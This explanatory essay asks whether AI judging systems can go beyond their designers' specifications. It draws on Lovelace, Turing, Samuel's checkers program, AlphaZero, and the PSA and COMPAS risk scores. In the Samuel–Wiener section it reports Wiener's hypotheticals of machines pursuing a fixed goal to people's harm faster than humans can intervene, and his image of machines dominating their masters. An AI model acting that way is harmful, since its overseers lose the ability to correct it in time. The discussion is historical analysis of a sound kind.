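# Can an AI judge go beyond what its designers wrote?

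## What "going beyond the program" can mean

An AI judge is a computer system that decides legal cases or helps a human judge decide them. Much court software handles supporting tasks, such as searching documents or running hearings online, but some informs the decision itself. The law professor Tania Sourdin, in *Judge v Robot?* (2018), described a Mexican program, Expertius, that advised judges and clerks on whether a claimant qualified for a pension. She also noted that American courts were already using predictions of reoffending to help set sentences. She listed the translation of law into code and the use of discretion among the problems such systems raise.

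Many of these systems learn from examples, so no programmer writes out their rules. Their designers still fix the code, the information the system receives, the examples and the measure of success in advance. Together, these make up the system's specification. A litigant, or an official who has to approve the system, often has little else to judge it by, so it matters whether the system can do things that its specification does not contain. People were arguing about that a century before electronic computers existed.

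### Lovelace's claim and Turing's replies

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published an English translation of an article on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In her attached *Notes by the Translator*, she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the machine's powers. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". In her view, it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, and it could follow a mathematical analysis but could not anticipate mathematical truths.

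She thought the engine could do more than that sentence suggests. Her main worked example was the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence in which the engine computes each number from the earlier ones, and she calculated that the same twenty-five operation cards would be enough for all of them. She thought the engine might compose music if someone could express the relations between pitched sounds in a form it could operate on. She wrote that one could even invent arbitrary laws for series and get results that nobody would otherwise have thought of, though she expected little from this beyond amusement. So she did not count an unexpected result as origination.

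Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, answered Ada Lovelace a century later in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). In the popular version of her remark, a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do, but Turing pointed out in a footnote that the word "only" is not hers. He gave two replies.

One of Turing's replies was that machines surprised him "with great frequency", mostly because he had not calculated carefully enough what they would do. He thought the view that machines cannot surprise us rested on a false assumption, that a mind which grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. Elsewhere in the paper he described a small program of his own, using 1,000 units of storage, that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the result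 for an untried number. Turing did not expect the argument from surprise to silence his critic, who would probably say that the surprise came from a creative act in the observer and did the machine no credit.

The other reply was that people can build a machine to learn. Turing proposed writing a program that imitates a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and then educating it. The builder designs the machine so that a punishment signal makes whatever came just before it less likely to happen again, and a reward signal makes it more likely. He wrote that the teacher of such a machine will often be "very largely ignorant" of what goes on inside it. He saw an apparent paradox in the idea of learning, since rules that completely describe how the machine will react, whatever its history, seem to leave nothing for learning to change. He answered that those complete rules never change, and that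 learning alters more modest rules that hold only for a time. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, presumably because ordinary laws change under it while the procedure for making them stays in place.

The surprises Turing described show that people cannot foresee everything a program will do, and his child machine shows how a system might acquire rules that nobody wrote. Neither gives the machine any control over the teacher's verdict. Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher or some other criterion, and in his account that criterion comes from outside the machine.

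### Four different claims

"Going beyond the program" can mean at least four things, though people in the later dispute often treat them as one. That dispute includes the exchange around 1960 between the mathematician Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel, who had written a checkers program that learned.

An *unforeseen output* is one that the designers did not predict. Suppose a ministry turns its sentencing guidelines into code, with every reduction and increase written out. One day the program gives an armed robber a shorter sentence than his unarmed lookout, because two reductions multiplied. Nobody expected this, but every step of it is in the code, so the example is consistent with Lovelace's view.

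An *unwritten rule* is a regularity in the system's behaviour that no designer wrote down. A system that has learned from past eviction cases might find for the landlord nearly every time the tenant has filed no written defence, although its code never mentions written defences. This may be good law, or it may be a habit the system has copied from overworked judges. Someone has to test the finished system, because reading the code would not reveal the rule, let alone show which explanation is right.

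A *new result* is a sound answer that the training data did not contain and the designers did not know. Imagine a system that works through a tax statute and finds that two sections, read together, exempt a certain kind of payment. No court or commentator had noticed this, and the tax lawyers who check the argument agree with it. The main difficulty is judging soundness, because new arguments are easy to produce and a court needs a way to tell which ones are good.

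A *changed standard* means that the system replaces its designers' test of a right answer with a different one. For example, designers might tell a system to uphold every contract that meets the formal requirements, but it begins to strike down contracts it rates as unfair because it now treats fairness as the measure of a correct decision. A system that misread the date on a signature would instead be failing the original test. The closest legal parallel is overruling, where a court declares that an earlier decision is no longer good law.

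Evidence that a system goes beyond its program in one of these senses is poor evidence that it does so in another. For example, a system can regularly surprise its designers without ever producing a new result. It can also reach a new result through a search that uses only rules people wrote.

### What the designers fix and what training does

Take a tribunal that receives some claims after the filing deadline and has to decide which of them to admit. If its staff commission a system that learns to do this from past decisions, the designers will have to settle most or all of the following:

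- the inputs, meaning the facts about each case that the system receives (a fact that is not among them, and that none of them reflects, cannot affect the outcome);
- the hypothesis space, which is the set of all input-output rules that the system could end up with;
- the objective, the quantity that training pushes up or down, for instance the number of past cases in which the system disagrees with the tribunal;
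- the training data, here the past decisions;
- the update rule, the procedure that changes the system in the light of its errors;
- the instructions, if the system is a language model that takes its task from written text.

Training adjusts the system's parameters, the numbers that determine which rule in the hypothesis space it follows. A simple score has a handful of parameters, while a large language model has billions. In a typical set-up, they start at more or less arbitrary values. The system gives an answer for a past case, and the program compares it with the tribunal's decision. The update rule then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the objective. After many rounds the designers stop, and the system has learned the rule that its parameters now encode. A court is interested in generalisation, which is how well the system does on cases that were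 not in the training data. A fixed model keeps the same parameters once it is in use, while an adaptive model goes on learning from new cases.

The designers choose the procedure but not the final numbers. They also may not know everything they have fixed. A team that trains a system on 100,000 judgments has fixed the data, even if nobody on the team has read more than a few hundred of them. Including instructions in the list also goes back to Turing. He observed that a teacher who uses only rewards and punishments cannot convey more information to the pupil than the number of rewards and punishments given. He therefore wanted a second channel for giving the machine orders in a language.

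### Why past cases are not enough

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that designers must build in some assumptions and cannot leave everything to the past decisions, even if they distrust their own judgement. An example small enough to count by hand shows why.

Suppose the tribunal's system receives three yes/no facts about each late claim: whether the claimant was ill, had no lawyer, and gave notice that the claim would be late. This makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible cases. A rule must assign "admit" or "refuse" to each case, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A learner without assumptions starts with all 256 as candidates.

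Now the tribunal decides five of the eight cases. Each decision eliminates the half of the remaining rules that give the opposite answer, so the count falls from 256 to 128, 64, 32, 16 and finally 8. These 8 rules match all five decisions and cover every possible combination of answers to the three open cases, so for each open case, 4 of them give "admit" and 4 give "refuse".

| Ill | No lawyer | Gave notice | Tribunal | The 8 surviving rules | Learner limited to lists |
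|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | admitted | all admit | admit |
| yes | yes | no | refused | all refuse | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | refused | all refuse | refuse |
| no | yes | no | refused | all refuse | refuse |
| no | no | no | refused | all refuse | refuse |
| yes | yes | yes | open | 4 admit, 4 refuse | admit |
| yes | no | no | open | 4 admit, 4 refuse | refuse |
| no | no | yes | open | 4 admit, 4 refuse | refuse |

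More decisions would not break the tie. Even after seven, two rules would be left, and they would give different results for the eighth case. The learner has memorised the tribunal's record and has no basis for deciding any claim outside it.

Suppose instead that the designers allow only rules of the form "admit if all the facts on this list hold". Three facts give 8 possible lists, including the empty one, which admits everybody. The tribunal first admitted a claimant who had a lawyer, so "no lawyer" cannot be on the list, and four lists remain: the empty list, illness alone, notice alone, and illness with notice. It then refused an ill claimant who gave no notice, which removes the empty list and illness alone. Third, it refused a claimant who gave notice but was not ill, which removes notice alone. The only remaining rule is to admit the late claim if the claimant was ill and gave notice,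 and this rule settles all three open cases.

No designer wrote that rule down, so it is unwritten in the sense given above. But it was one of the eight rules the designers had left possible.

Mitchell used "bias" to mean whatever makes a learner prefer one rule to another, beyond agreement with the examples. He did not mean it as a criticism, since a learner without bias cannot go past its examples. But the bias the designers chose in this example also prevents the system from learning 248 of the 256 rules. Suppose the tribunal's real practice is to admit claimants who gave notice and who either were ill or had a lawyer. That practice fits all five decisions, but no list can express it, so no number of past cases will teach it to the system. *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (Utgoff and Mitchell, 1982) called this a fundamental difficulty of learning programs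 with a fixed language for describing concepts, and proposed a framework that would extend the language automatically. Extending the language widens the hypothesis space, but the designers still write the procedure that extends it, which is Turing's point about complete rules and modest ones.

A less visible problem is that the learner can fit every past case and still give wrong answers with certainty. The lists above could include "no lawyer" but not "had a lawyer". If both were allowed, two other lists of the same length would fit the five decisions just as well: "ill and represented" and "represented and gave notice". Each gives different answers on the open cases. The certainty in the last column of the table came from the designers' choice of which facts a list may include, and nothing in the tribunal's record supports that choice over the alternative.

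David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem extends the tie to all learning methods. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996) showed that, loosely speaking, for any two methods, the first does better on unseen cases under as many possible rules as the second does. If every possible rule is equally likely to be the true one, every method gets half of the unseen yes/no cases wrong on average.

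How much this matters depends on whether it is reasonable to treat all rules as equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, object that nobody has given a good reason to do so, and that it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. The tribunal example supports their objection, since with equal weight on all 256 rules, the five decisions carry no information about the other three cases. They still accept the narrower lesson that no method can learn from data alone in every situation. They add that many standard methods take the assumption they rely on as an explicit input alongside the data, so a designer can state and defend it. Wolpert's later essay, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), emphasises how well a method matches the problems that actually occur. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity,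 and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) goes further and argues that real problems share much of their structure, and that the built-in preferences of neural networks suit it. That would explain why large networks generalise without anyone restricting them to something as narrow as lists. But a preference for simple rules is still an assumption, and the designers have to find out whether it suits the decisions of a particular tribunal.

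### How the law handles cases that nobody foresaw

Lawyers faced the same difficulty long before engineers did. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961), compares two fathers on their way to church. One tells his son that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering. The other takes off his own hat and says that this is the right way to behave. The second boy has to work out what to copy, including whether it matters which hand he uses, how fast he moves, or whether he puts the hat under the seat. Hart says the child relies on common sense and on what he knows of the purposes that adults think important. In Mitchell's vocabulary, the child has a good bias.

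Legislation is like the father who gives an order, and precedent is like the father who sets an example. Legislators also choose how much to settle in advance. A rule in the narrow sense requires something specific, such as filing within 28 days. A standard uses a broad term, such as "reasonable care" in negligence law, and leaves courts to decide afterwards what it required in the circumstances.

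Even specific rules leave some cases undecided, which Hart called their open texture. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers a car. Whether it covers roller skates or an electric toy car is unclear, because the people who made the rule did not consider them or decide how much quiet to give up for children's play. Someone has to make that choice when such a case comes up. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller doubted that even the plain cases could be settled by the rule's words alone. As Schauer (2008) recounts in *Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller imagined a working military truck used as a memorial, and argued that nobody could tell whether the ban covered it without asking what the ban was for.

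Hart also described a world without this problem. It would have a finite number of features, and people would know all of them and every way they could combine, so legislators could provide for every possibility in advance. The tribunal example is such a world. It has only three facts and eight cases, so a clerk could fill in the whole table without a learning system. But actual disputes involve facts that nobody put in the table. Designers who write a language model's instructions in English face open texture because they can fix the words without fixing every application of them. A system that has to choose how to apply an instruction in an unclear case has not thereby changed its standard.

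One way to deal with the edges is to deny that they exist, as formalists do. Formalism means deciding by the stated legal rule alone, without regard to sympathy or consequences. Hart thought that it achieves predictability by prejudging future cases "in the dark", before anyone knows what they contain. The learner limited to lists achieves predictability in a similar way.

A precedent is a court's decision on a point of law that binds or guides later courts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* stresses that in the common law of England and the United States, a precedent can bind later courts even if it was wrong. But a later court may distinguish the precedent, which means pointing to a difference in the facts and making a narrower ruling. That ruling must keep the factors that the earlier ruling relied on and be consistent with its result.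 In the encyclopedia's example, a trustee gives away trust property that he had no right to give, and the first court holds that the recipient must return it. A later court can let another recipient keep such a gift because he had relied on it and would now be worse off if he had to return it.

A system with a fixed list of inputs cannot distinguish two cases by a fact that is not on the list. The tribunal in the table refused a claimant who was ill, had no lawyer and gave no notice. If the same three facts were true of the next claimant, but he had also been unconscious until the deadline passed, a human judge could distinguish the earlier refusal and admit the claim. The system receives only the three facts, so it must give both claimants the same answer, however well it has learned.

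Overruling goes further, since it ends an earlier decision's binding force on the ground that the decision was wrong. Whether a machine could do that depends partly on its authority, because legal systems grant the power according to a court's rank. An appeal court can overrule the decisions of lower courts and often its own, though usually only if its own were clearly wrong. A trial judge who is convinced that a higher court made a mistake must still follow the precedent or find a way to distinguish it, even if the judge is right.

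## Samuel's checkers program and the dispute with Wiener

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, faced the same choices as the designers of the tribunal's system when he wrote a program that learned to play checkers in the 1950s. Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that the program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it in only eight to ten hours of playing time. Norbert Wiener based a general argument about machines on this result. Whether the result supports his argument depends on what Samuel gave the program and what it learned by playing.

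### How the program learned

The program chose its moves by looking ahead. From the current position it generated every legal move, then every reply, and so on. It normally went at least three moves deep, and further, up to a limit of twenty, if captures were still possible. It could not search to the end of the game, which would have involved something like 10⁴⁰ choices, so it scored each position where it stopped. It then worked backwards from those scores, as if it would always choose the move with the highest score and its opponent would always choose the one with the lowest.

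Samuel wrote a list of 38 features of a position, each of which the program could express as a small number. One was the number of men a side had in the centre, and another was the number of squares it could move to. To score a position, the program multiplied each feature by a weight and added the results. It used 16 of the features at a time and held the other 22 in reserve. Samuel did not specify how much each feature should count, or even whether a feature was good or bad for the side that had it.

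Nobody marked the program's moves as right or wrong, so it needed another way to find its errors. A crude score does less harm the further ahead the program searches, so Samuel aimed to make a position's initial score match the score from a search. Suppose a position initially scores 5, and a search on the next turn gives 9. The initial score was probably too low, so the features that raised it should get more weight and those that lowered it should get less. The program kept a running record of how well each feature had agreed with the direction of the error, and it reset the weights from those records.

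After each move, the program also put a mark against the active feature with the weakest record. When a feature had eight marks, it went to the bottom of the reserve list, and the feature at the top replaced it. The program replaced a feature every eight moves on average, so a discarded feature got another chance after about 176 moves.

Samuel kept training from changing one more feature, the difference in pieces between the two sides. He decided that it was good to have more pieces than the opponent, and that a king was worth one and a half ordinary men. With the sign reversed, he wrote, the program would play give-away checkers, where the aim is to lose, and practice would make it better at losing. He regarded the sign as one of the instructions that defined the machine's task. Fixing this feature also closed a loophole in the learning procedure, which favours scores that agree with later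 scores. A program could otherwise get perfect agreement by counting the squares on the board, since their number never changes.

To test the learning, Samuel had the program play itself. One copy, Alpha, adjusted its weights as it played. The other, Beta, kept the same weights for a whole game and took over Alpha's if Alpha won. In the first 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. Its progress was erratic, with six wins in the second set of seven games but only two in the last. At least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point. Samuel then made several changes, such as replacing features more slowly, and in the first 28 games of the next series Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6.

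Alpha's opponent was usually a slightly older version of itself, so these results are better evidence of steady learning than of strong play. Samuel warned that the two series were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error stopped Beta from copying Alpha during part of the second series. Fairly good amateurs who played the machine during the first series found it "tricky but beatable". After 28 games it still could not win an ending with two kings against one in a double corner.

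The program kept improving, using weights that Samuel never wrote down. By 1964 it consistently beat him, according to the journalist Gilbert Burck in *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964). The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* recounts that Samuel's work, including a well-known game against a player named Robert Nealey, left the false impression that computers had solved checkers. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel acknowledged that his program still could not outplay masters.

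### The exchange in *Science*

Wiener was a mathematician at MIT and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Wiener (1960) used IBM's checkers program as a main example in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", against the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. That belief resembles the popular version of Lovelace's remark. He accepted that the program could consider only a rigid set of factors, but he wrote that its tactics might still be quite unforeseen, and he saw originality in the detailed weighting of its strategy.

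Samuel's paper supports that claim about unforeseen outputs and unwritten rules. Wiener worried that people might understand such a machine too late. He allowed that in principle they may be able to understand any machine they build eventually, but if it works much faster than they do, it may finish before they see what is wrong. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns strategy from war games and wins on points at the cost of national survival, because the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted.

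In both of Wiener's examples, the machine does exactly what its designers' measure of success requires, and the harm comes from that measure staying the same. Wiener came closer to the idea of a changed measure when he compared intelligent machines to the clever Greek slaves who must often have dominated their Roman masters. But he did not explain how a machine that learns weights for checkers would acquire a purpose of its own.

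Samuel answered in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in", according to the extracts on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He held that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer specified. Burck similarly described a computer's conclusions as "the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it".

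Samuel was mainly denying that a machine can change its standard. He could deny this and still accept that his program surprised him, since a person may write every rule of a procedure without knowing what it will produce. He was also sceptical that machines produce new results. In Burck's account, he insisted that the program beat him because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years, and not because it used information or techniques "unknown or unknowable to man".

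Separating these meanings resolves much of the dispute. Samuel and Wiener both thought a program could defeat its author, and neither had an example of one that had replaced the aim its author gave it. But Samuel thought people would stay in control, because a machine can do nothing until someone has shown it how to proceed. He applied this even to programs that modify their own rules, or the way they modify them. Wiener thought that showing a machine how to proceed does not keep people in control if nobody can work out the consequences in time.

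Samuel's own experiments support Wiener on that point. Samuel wrote every rule for changing the weights, but he had to run the games to find out what the weights would be. He admitted that he had been unable to define some concepts checkers experts seemed to use, and that he had found some of his features more or less by accident. He understood the learning procedure much better than he understood checkers. Similarly, a company could thoroughly understand how it trained a system for a court and still be unable to explain why the system gives so much weight to a late filing.

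Samuel did not change his mind. In 1981 he sent the mathematician P. R. Masani comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's. In the drafts, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later views an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". Yet he endorsed a line from the earlier paper in which Wiener said the danger came from machines that embody "our own stupidities and shortcomings" rather than from any independent will, a description that fits the bottle factory well.

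### What a weighted sum cannot learn

Samuel's program had a limit that practice could not remove, as an example with two features shows. Suppose a man on square A is worth one point, and so is a man on square B, but men on both squares get in each other's way and are worth nothing together.

| Man on A | Man on B | True value | A + B | A + B − 2 × (A × B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
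| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

With weights of 1 and 1, a weighted sum gets the first three rows right but gives 2 for the pair instead of 0. No other weights get all four rows right. In any weighted sum, even one with a constant added, the scores for "neither" and "both" must add up to the same total as the scores for "A only" and "B only", but the true values add up to 0 and 2. A learner that minimizes the average squared error on these four positions scores each of them ½, so it ignores both features. The same contradiction arises if the sum only has to give a yes or no, with "yes" above some cut-off.

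The last column adds a third feature, the product of A and B, which is 1 only if both men are there. A weight of −2 on this feature cancels the surplus, since 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Training could easily set the weight to −2, but only after someone had added the product to the list of features.

Samuel combined features by hand. He could define four combined features from any two simple ones: "both", "only the first", "only the second" and "neither". His 27 simple features make 351 pairs, or 1,404 combined features, which he thought were too many to use at once. He chose three pairs, giving twelve combined features. After 42 games of the second series, six of the program's twelve top-ranked features were combined ones. The combined feature with the largest weight joined safe freedom of movement to control of the centre. The program had learned that these combinations mattered, but it could not learn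 anything about the other 348 pairs.

Samuel thought a program ought to generate its own features, but reported that nobody had a satisfactory way to make it do so. His second paper replaced the weighted sum with "signature tables". Each table stores a separate value for each combination of several features, so it can hold the pattern 0, 1, 1, 0 directly. The designer still has to decide which features share a table.

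A neural network can learn the missing feature during training. Suppose A and B feed two intermediate units in a small network, and each unit outputs its total, or zero if the total is negative. If the first unit computes A + B and the second computes A + B − 1, the second is above zero only when both men are present. The first output minus twice the second is then 1 when exactly one man is present and 0 otherwise. The designer chooses the number of units and how they treat negative totals, but doesn't have to assign one of them to detect the pair. Training can find suitable numbers from the four examples, although a network this small sometimes gets stuck on a worse answer.

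This greatly relaxes the limit but does not remove it. The network can represent rules that no weighted sum of A and B can express, and the designers do not have to name the combinations in advance. But they still choose the network and the training procedure, which supplies the bias that Mitchell showed every learner needs.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

Networks with millions of parameters eventually did for board games what Samuel had hoped a program would do. In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Its move 37 in the second game was on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would hardly ever play at that stage. Some commentators thought it was a mistake. DeepMind's team reported that AlphaGo had calculated a chance of about one in 10,000 that a human would play it.

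DeepMind had trained AlphaGo first on human games and then on games against itself. The low estimate came from the part that had learned to predict human moves. The program chose the move anyway because its search and its evaluation of the resulting positions favoured it. Move 37 was an unforeseen output. It may also have been a new result, as many professionals came to admire it, but winning one game of more than 200 moves is weak evidence that any particular move was sound.

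AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without any human games. DeepMind gave it the rules, a search procedure, a network that started with random parameters, and the aim of winning. In a later match of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, then a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

AlphaZero's training has much in common with that of Samuel's program. AlphaZero plays itself, searching ahead from each position. Training then shifts the network's preferred moves towards those the search favoured, and its estimate of each position towards the final result of the game. Samuel needed the piece count as a substitute for winning because his program could seldom search to the end of the game. AlphaZero played millions of games to the end, so its designers could use the result itself and let training determine what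 a piece is worth.

The match is strong evidence that AlphaZero's play is sound, but it does not show that AlphaZero had any knowledge that people lacked. It might have just calculated more, which is how Samuel explained his own defeats. One way to test this is to see whether people can learn something from the program and use it without the program's speed.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether people could learn chess concepts from AlphaZero. They searched the numbers inside its network for concepts, meaning patterns that go with a particular way of playing. They kept a concept only if another network could learn it from examples and if it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. For each concept, they picked chess positions that illustrated it. Four top grandmasters first tried to solve such positions unaided.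 They then studied the moves AlphaZero would have played and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than they had on the first ones.

Four players are a very small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. AlphaZero's choices also served as the correct answers, so the grandmasters' scores measured how closely they agreed with it. Schut and colleagues therefore wrote only that AlphaZero "may encode knowledge that extends beyond the existing human knowledge". But the grandmasters solved the last positions without access to AlphaZero's search. If the concepts were new to them, Samuel's explanation by speed and memory is incomplete for AlphaZero. Samuel's phrase was "unknown or unknowable", and the study suggests that a program can find things that people don't know but can learn.

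This is the best evidence from board games for a new result. Compared with Samuel, AlphaZero's designers left much more to training, but they kept the rules and the aim in their own hands:

| What someone or something had to settle | Samuel's program | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the game | Samuel | DeepMind |
| Features of a position | Samuel, in a list of 38 | training, within a network that DeepMind chose |
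| Combinations of features | Samuel, for three pairs | training |
| Weights | training, except for the piece count | training |
| How far to search | Samuel | DeepMind |
| What counts as doing well | Samuel: more pieces, as a step towards winning | DeepMind: the result of the game |

In chess, if a player has no legal move but is not in check, the game is a draw by stalemate. Some players still argue that the side that brought this about should win. AlphaZero's training could not have led it to treat stalemate as a win, because its designers scored every stalemate as a draw. In 2020, DeepMind researchers working with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik wanted to see how chess would play if stalemate counted as a win, so they changed the rule themselves and trained AlphaZero again from the beginning.

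## Risk scores in bail and sentencing

American courts that use risk scores depend on the developers to change them, much as AlphaZero depended on DeepMind. A risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again, based on how people with similar records behaved. Judges see these scores when deciding whom to release before trial and, in some states, when sentencing.

Two well-known risk scores are the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which has a public formula, and COMPAS, which has a secret one. Both are based on data about past defendants, so they may contain rules that nobody wrote in advance. It is a separate question whether a score already in use can respond to something its designers did not plan for, or change its standard.

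### How the PSA scores a defendant

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, now Arnold Ventures, hired two researchers to build the PSA. According to a fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019), they collected 1.5 million cases from 2001 to 2011 in nearly 300 jurisdictions and used about half of the cases. They had hundreds of facts about defendants to choose from, including employment and drug use, and kept the nine that predicted best. Facts available only by interviewing the defendant did not improve the predictions, so the PSA needs no interview.

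The researchers used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how much each factor changes the odds of a yes/no outcome. Suppose police rearrest 20 out of 100 released people who had no other charge pending, so the odds of rearrest are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If a pending charge raises the odds to 0.5 (about 33 people in 100), its odds ratio is 0.5 / 0.25, or 2. The researchers based each factor's points on its odds ratio, rounded to make scoring easier.

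The PSA adds up points for three outcomes separately, much as Samuel's program added up the features of a checkers position. These are the points in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from the organisation that supports courts using the tool:

| Factor | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at current arrest | – | 2 if 22 or younger | – |
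| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2, plus 1 if also 20 or younger |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 for a conviction of either kind | 1 | 1 for a conviction of either kind |
| Prior felony conviction | (see above) | 1 | (see above) |
| Prior violent conviction | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed court in the past two years | 2 for once, 4 for more | 1 for once, 2 for more | – |
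| Missed court longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |

The last column contains a combined feature like those Samuel had to add by hand. Being 20 or younger adds to the violence score only if the current offence is also violent.

Owen, an invented defendant, is 22 and under arrest for shoplifting. He already has a drug charge pending and one misdemeanor conviction, for which he paid a fine. He missed one hearing last year.

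- For missing court, he gets 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed hearing. That makes 4 points, and the guide converts 3 or 4 points into a score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 6.
- For a new arrest, he gets 2 points for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed hearing. That makes 7 points, and 7 or 8 points become a score of 5.
- For a new violent arrest, he gets 1 point for the pending charge and 1 for the conviction. A warning flag appears only at 4 points, so he has none.

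In the developers' data, 48% of people with a new-arrest score of 5 were arrested again before their case ended. If Owen had turned 23 the day before his arrest, he would have had 5 points, which gives a score of 4, and the rate for that score was 30%. One birthday could hardly change his behavior that much. The gap comes from the designers' choice to record age as a single cut-off and to group point totals into six scores.

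The researchers got the PSA's weights from data, as Samuel got his from games. Nobody decided in advance that a pending charge should count three times as much as a misdemeanor conviction in predicting a new arrest. In this sense the PSA contained an unwritten rule until its developers published the weights.

The learning ended when the developers completed the tool in 2013, and courts have used a fixed model ever since. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) forbids courts to alter the factors, the points or the conversion to scores. It also advises each jurisdiction to validate the tool every few years by comparing scores with what people went on to do. Validation measures the tool's errors but does not correct them, so if Owen attends every hearing, the next defendant with the same record will still get a 4. The PSA cannot revise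 itself, though its developers can issue a new version, which raises legal questions of its own.

### COMPAS and the *Loomis* case

COMPAS was developed by Northpointe, now called Equivant. It uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce three scores from 1 to 10, for pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. A separate part assesses needs such as housing and treatment. Northpointe said the risk scores depend largely on criminal history, with limited use of facts such as substance abuse. The company treated the weights and the way the formula combines the answers as a trade secret.

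The Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered a challenge to that secrecy in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales. The sentencing judge cited "the risk assessment tools", along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation. Loomis's two sentences included six years in prison.

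Loomis argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula. The court answered that he could see his scores and check the 21 questions and answers printed in the report, one of which recorded twelve previous arrests. Checking the answers allows a defendant to correct the number of arrests, but not to argue that the formula gives arrests too much weight. The two sides disagreed even about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis said it counted as a risk factor, while the state said the tool only compared each person with others of the same sex.

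The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence and set rules for later cases. A judge may consider a COMPAS score when diverting a low-risk offender from prison, assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, or setting the conditions of that supervision. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can be safely supervised in the community. The judge must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score.

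Using a risk score to divert someone from prison is hard to separate from using it to decide whether to imprison them, because diverting someone is a decision not to imprison them. In Loomis's case, the court relied on the sentencing judge's later statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

The court also required a written warning in every presentence report that includes a COMPAS score. It must tell the judge that:

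- the developer keeps the weights secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change;
- its developer designed it for corrections staff and not for sentencing.

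Researchers can test a secret formula from outside if they have its scores and know what happened afterwards. Dressel and Farid (2018) did this for COMPAS in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, using records of about 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, that the news organisation ProPublica had collected. COMPAS correctly predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years in 65.4% of cases. A simple formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions was right in 66.8% of the cases held back to test it.

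Dressel and Farid also gave short descriptions of 1,000 of these defendants to people recruited online. The majority answer was right 67% of the time, against 65.2% for COMPAS on the same defendants. That comparison favors the human participants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores, that the participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, and that people did considerably worse in later studies without such feedback. The two-feature formula received no feedback during its test. Its result suggests that the secret part of COMPAS added little or no accuracy in Broward County, though it does not show what is inside COMPAS.

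### Equally accurate models, different answers

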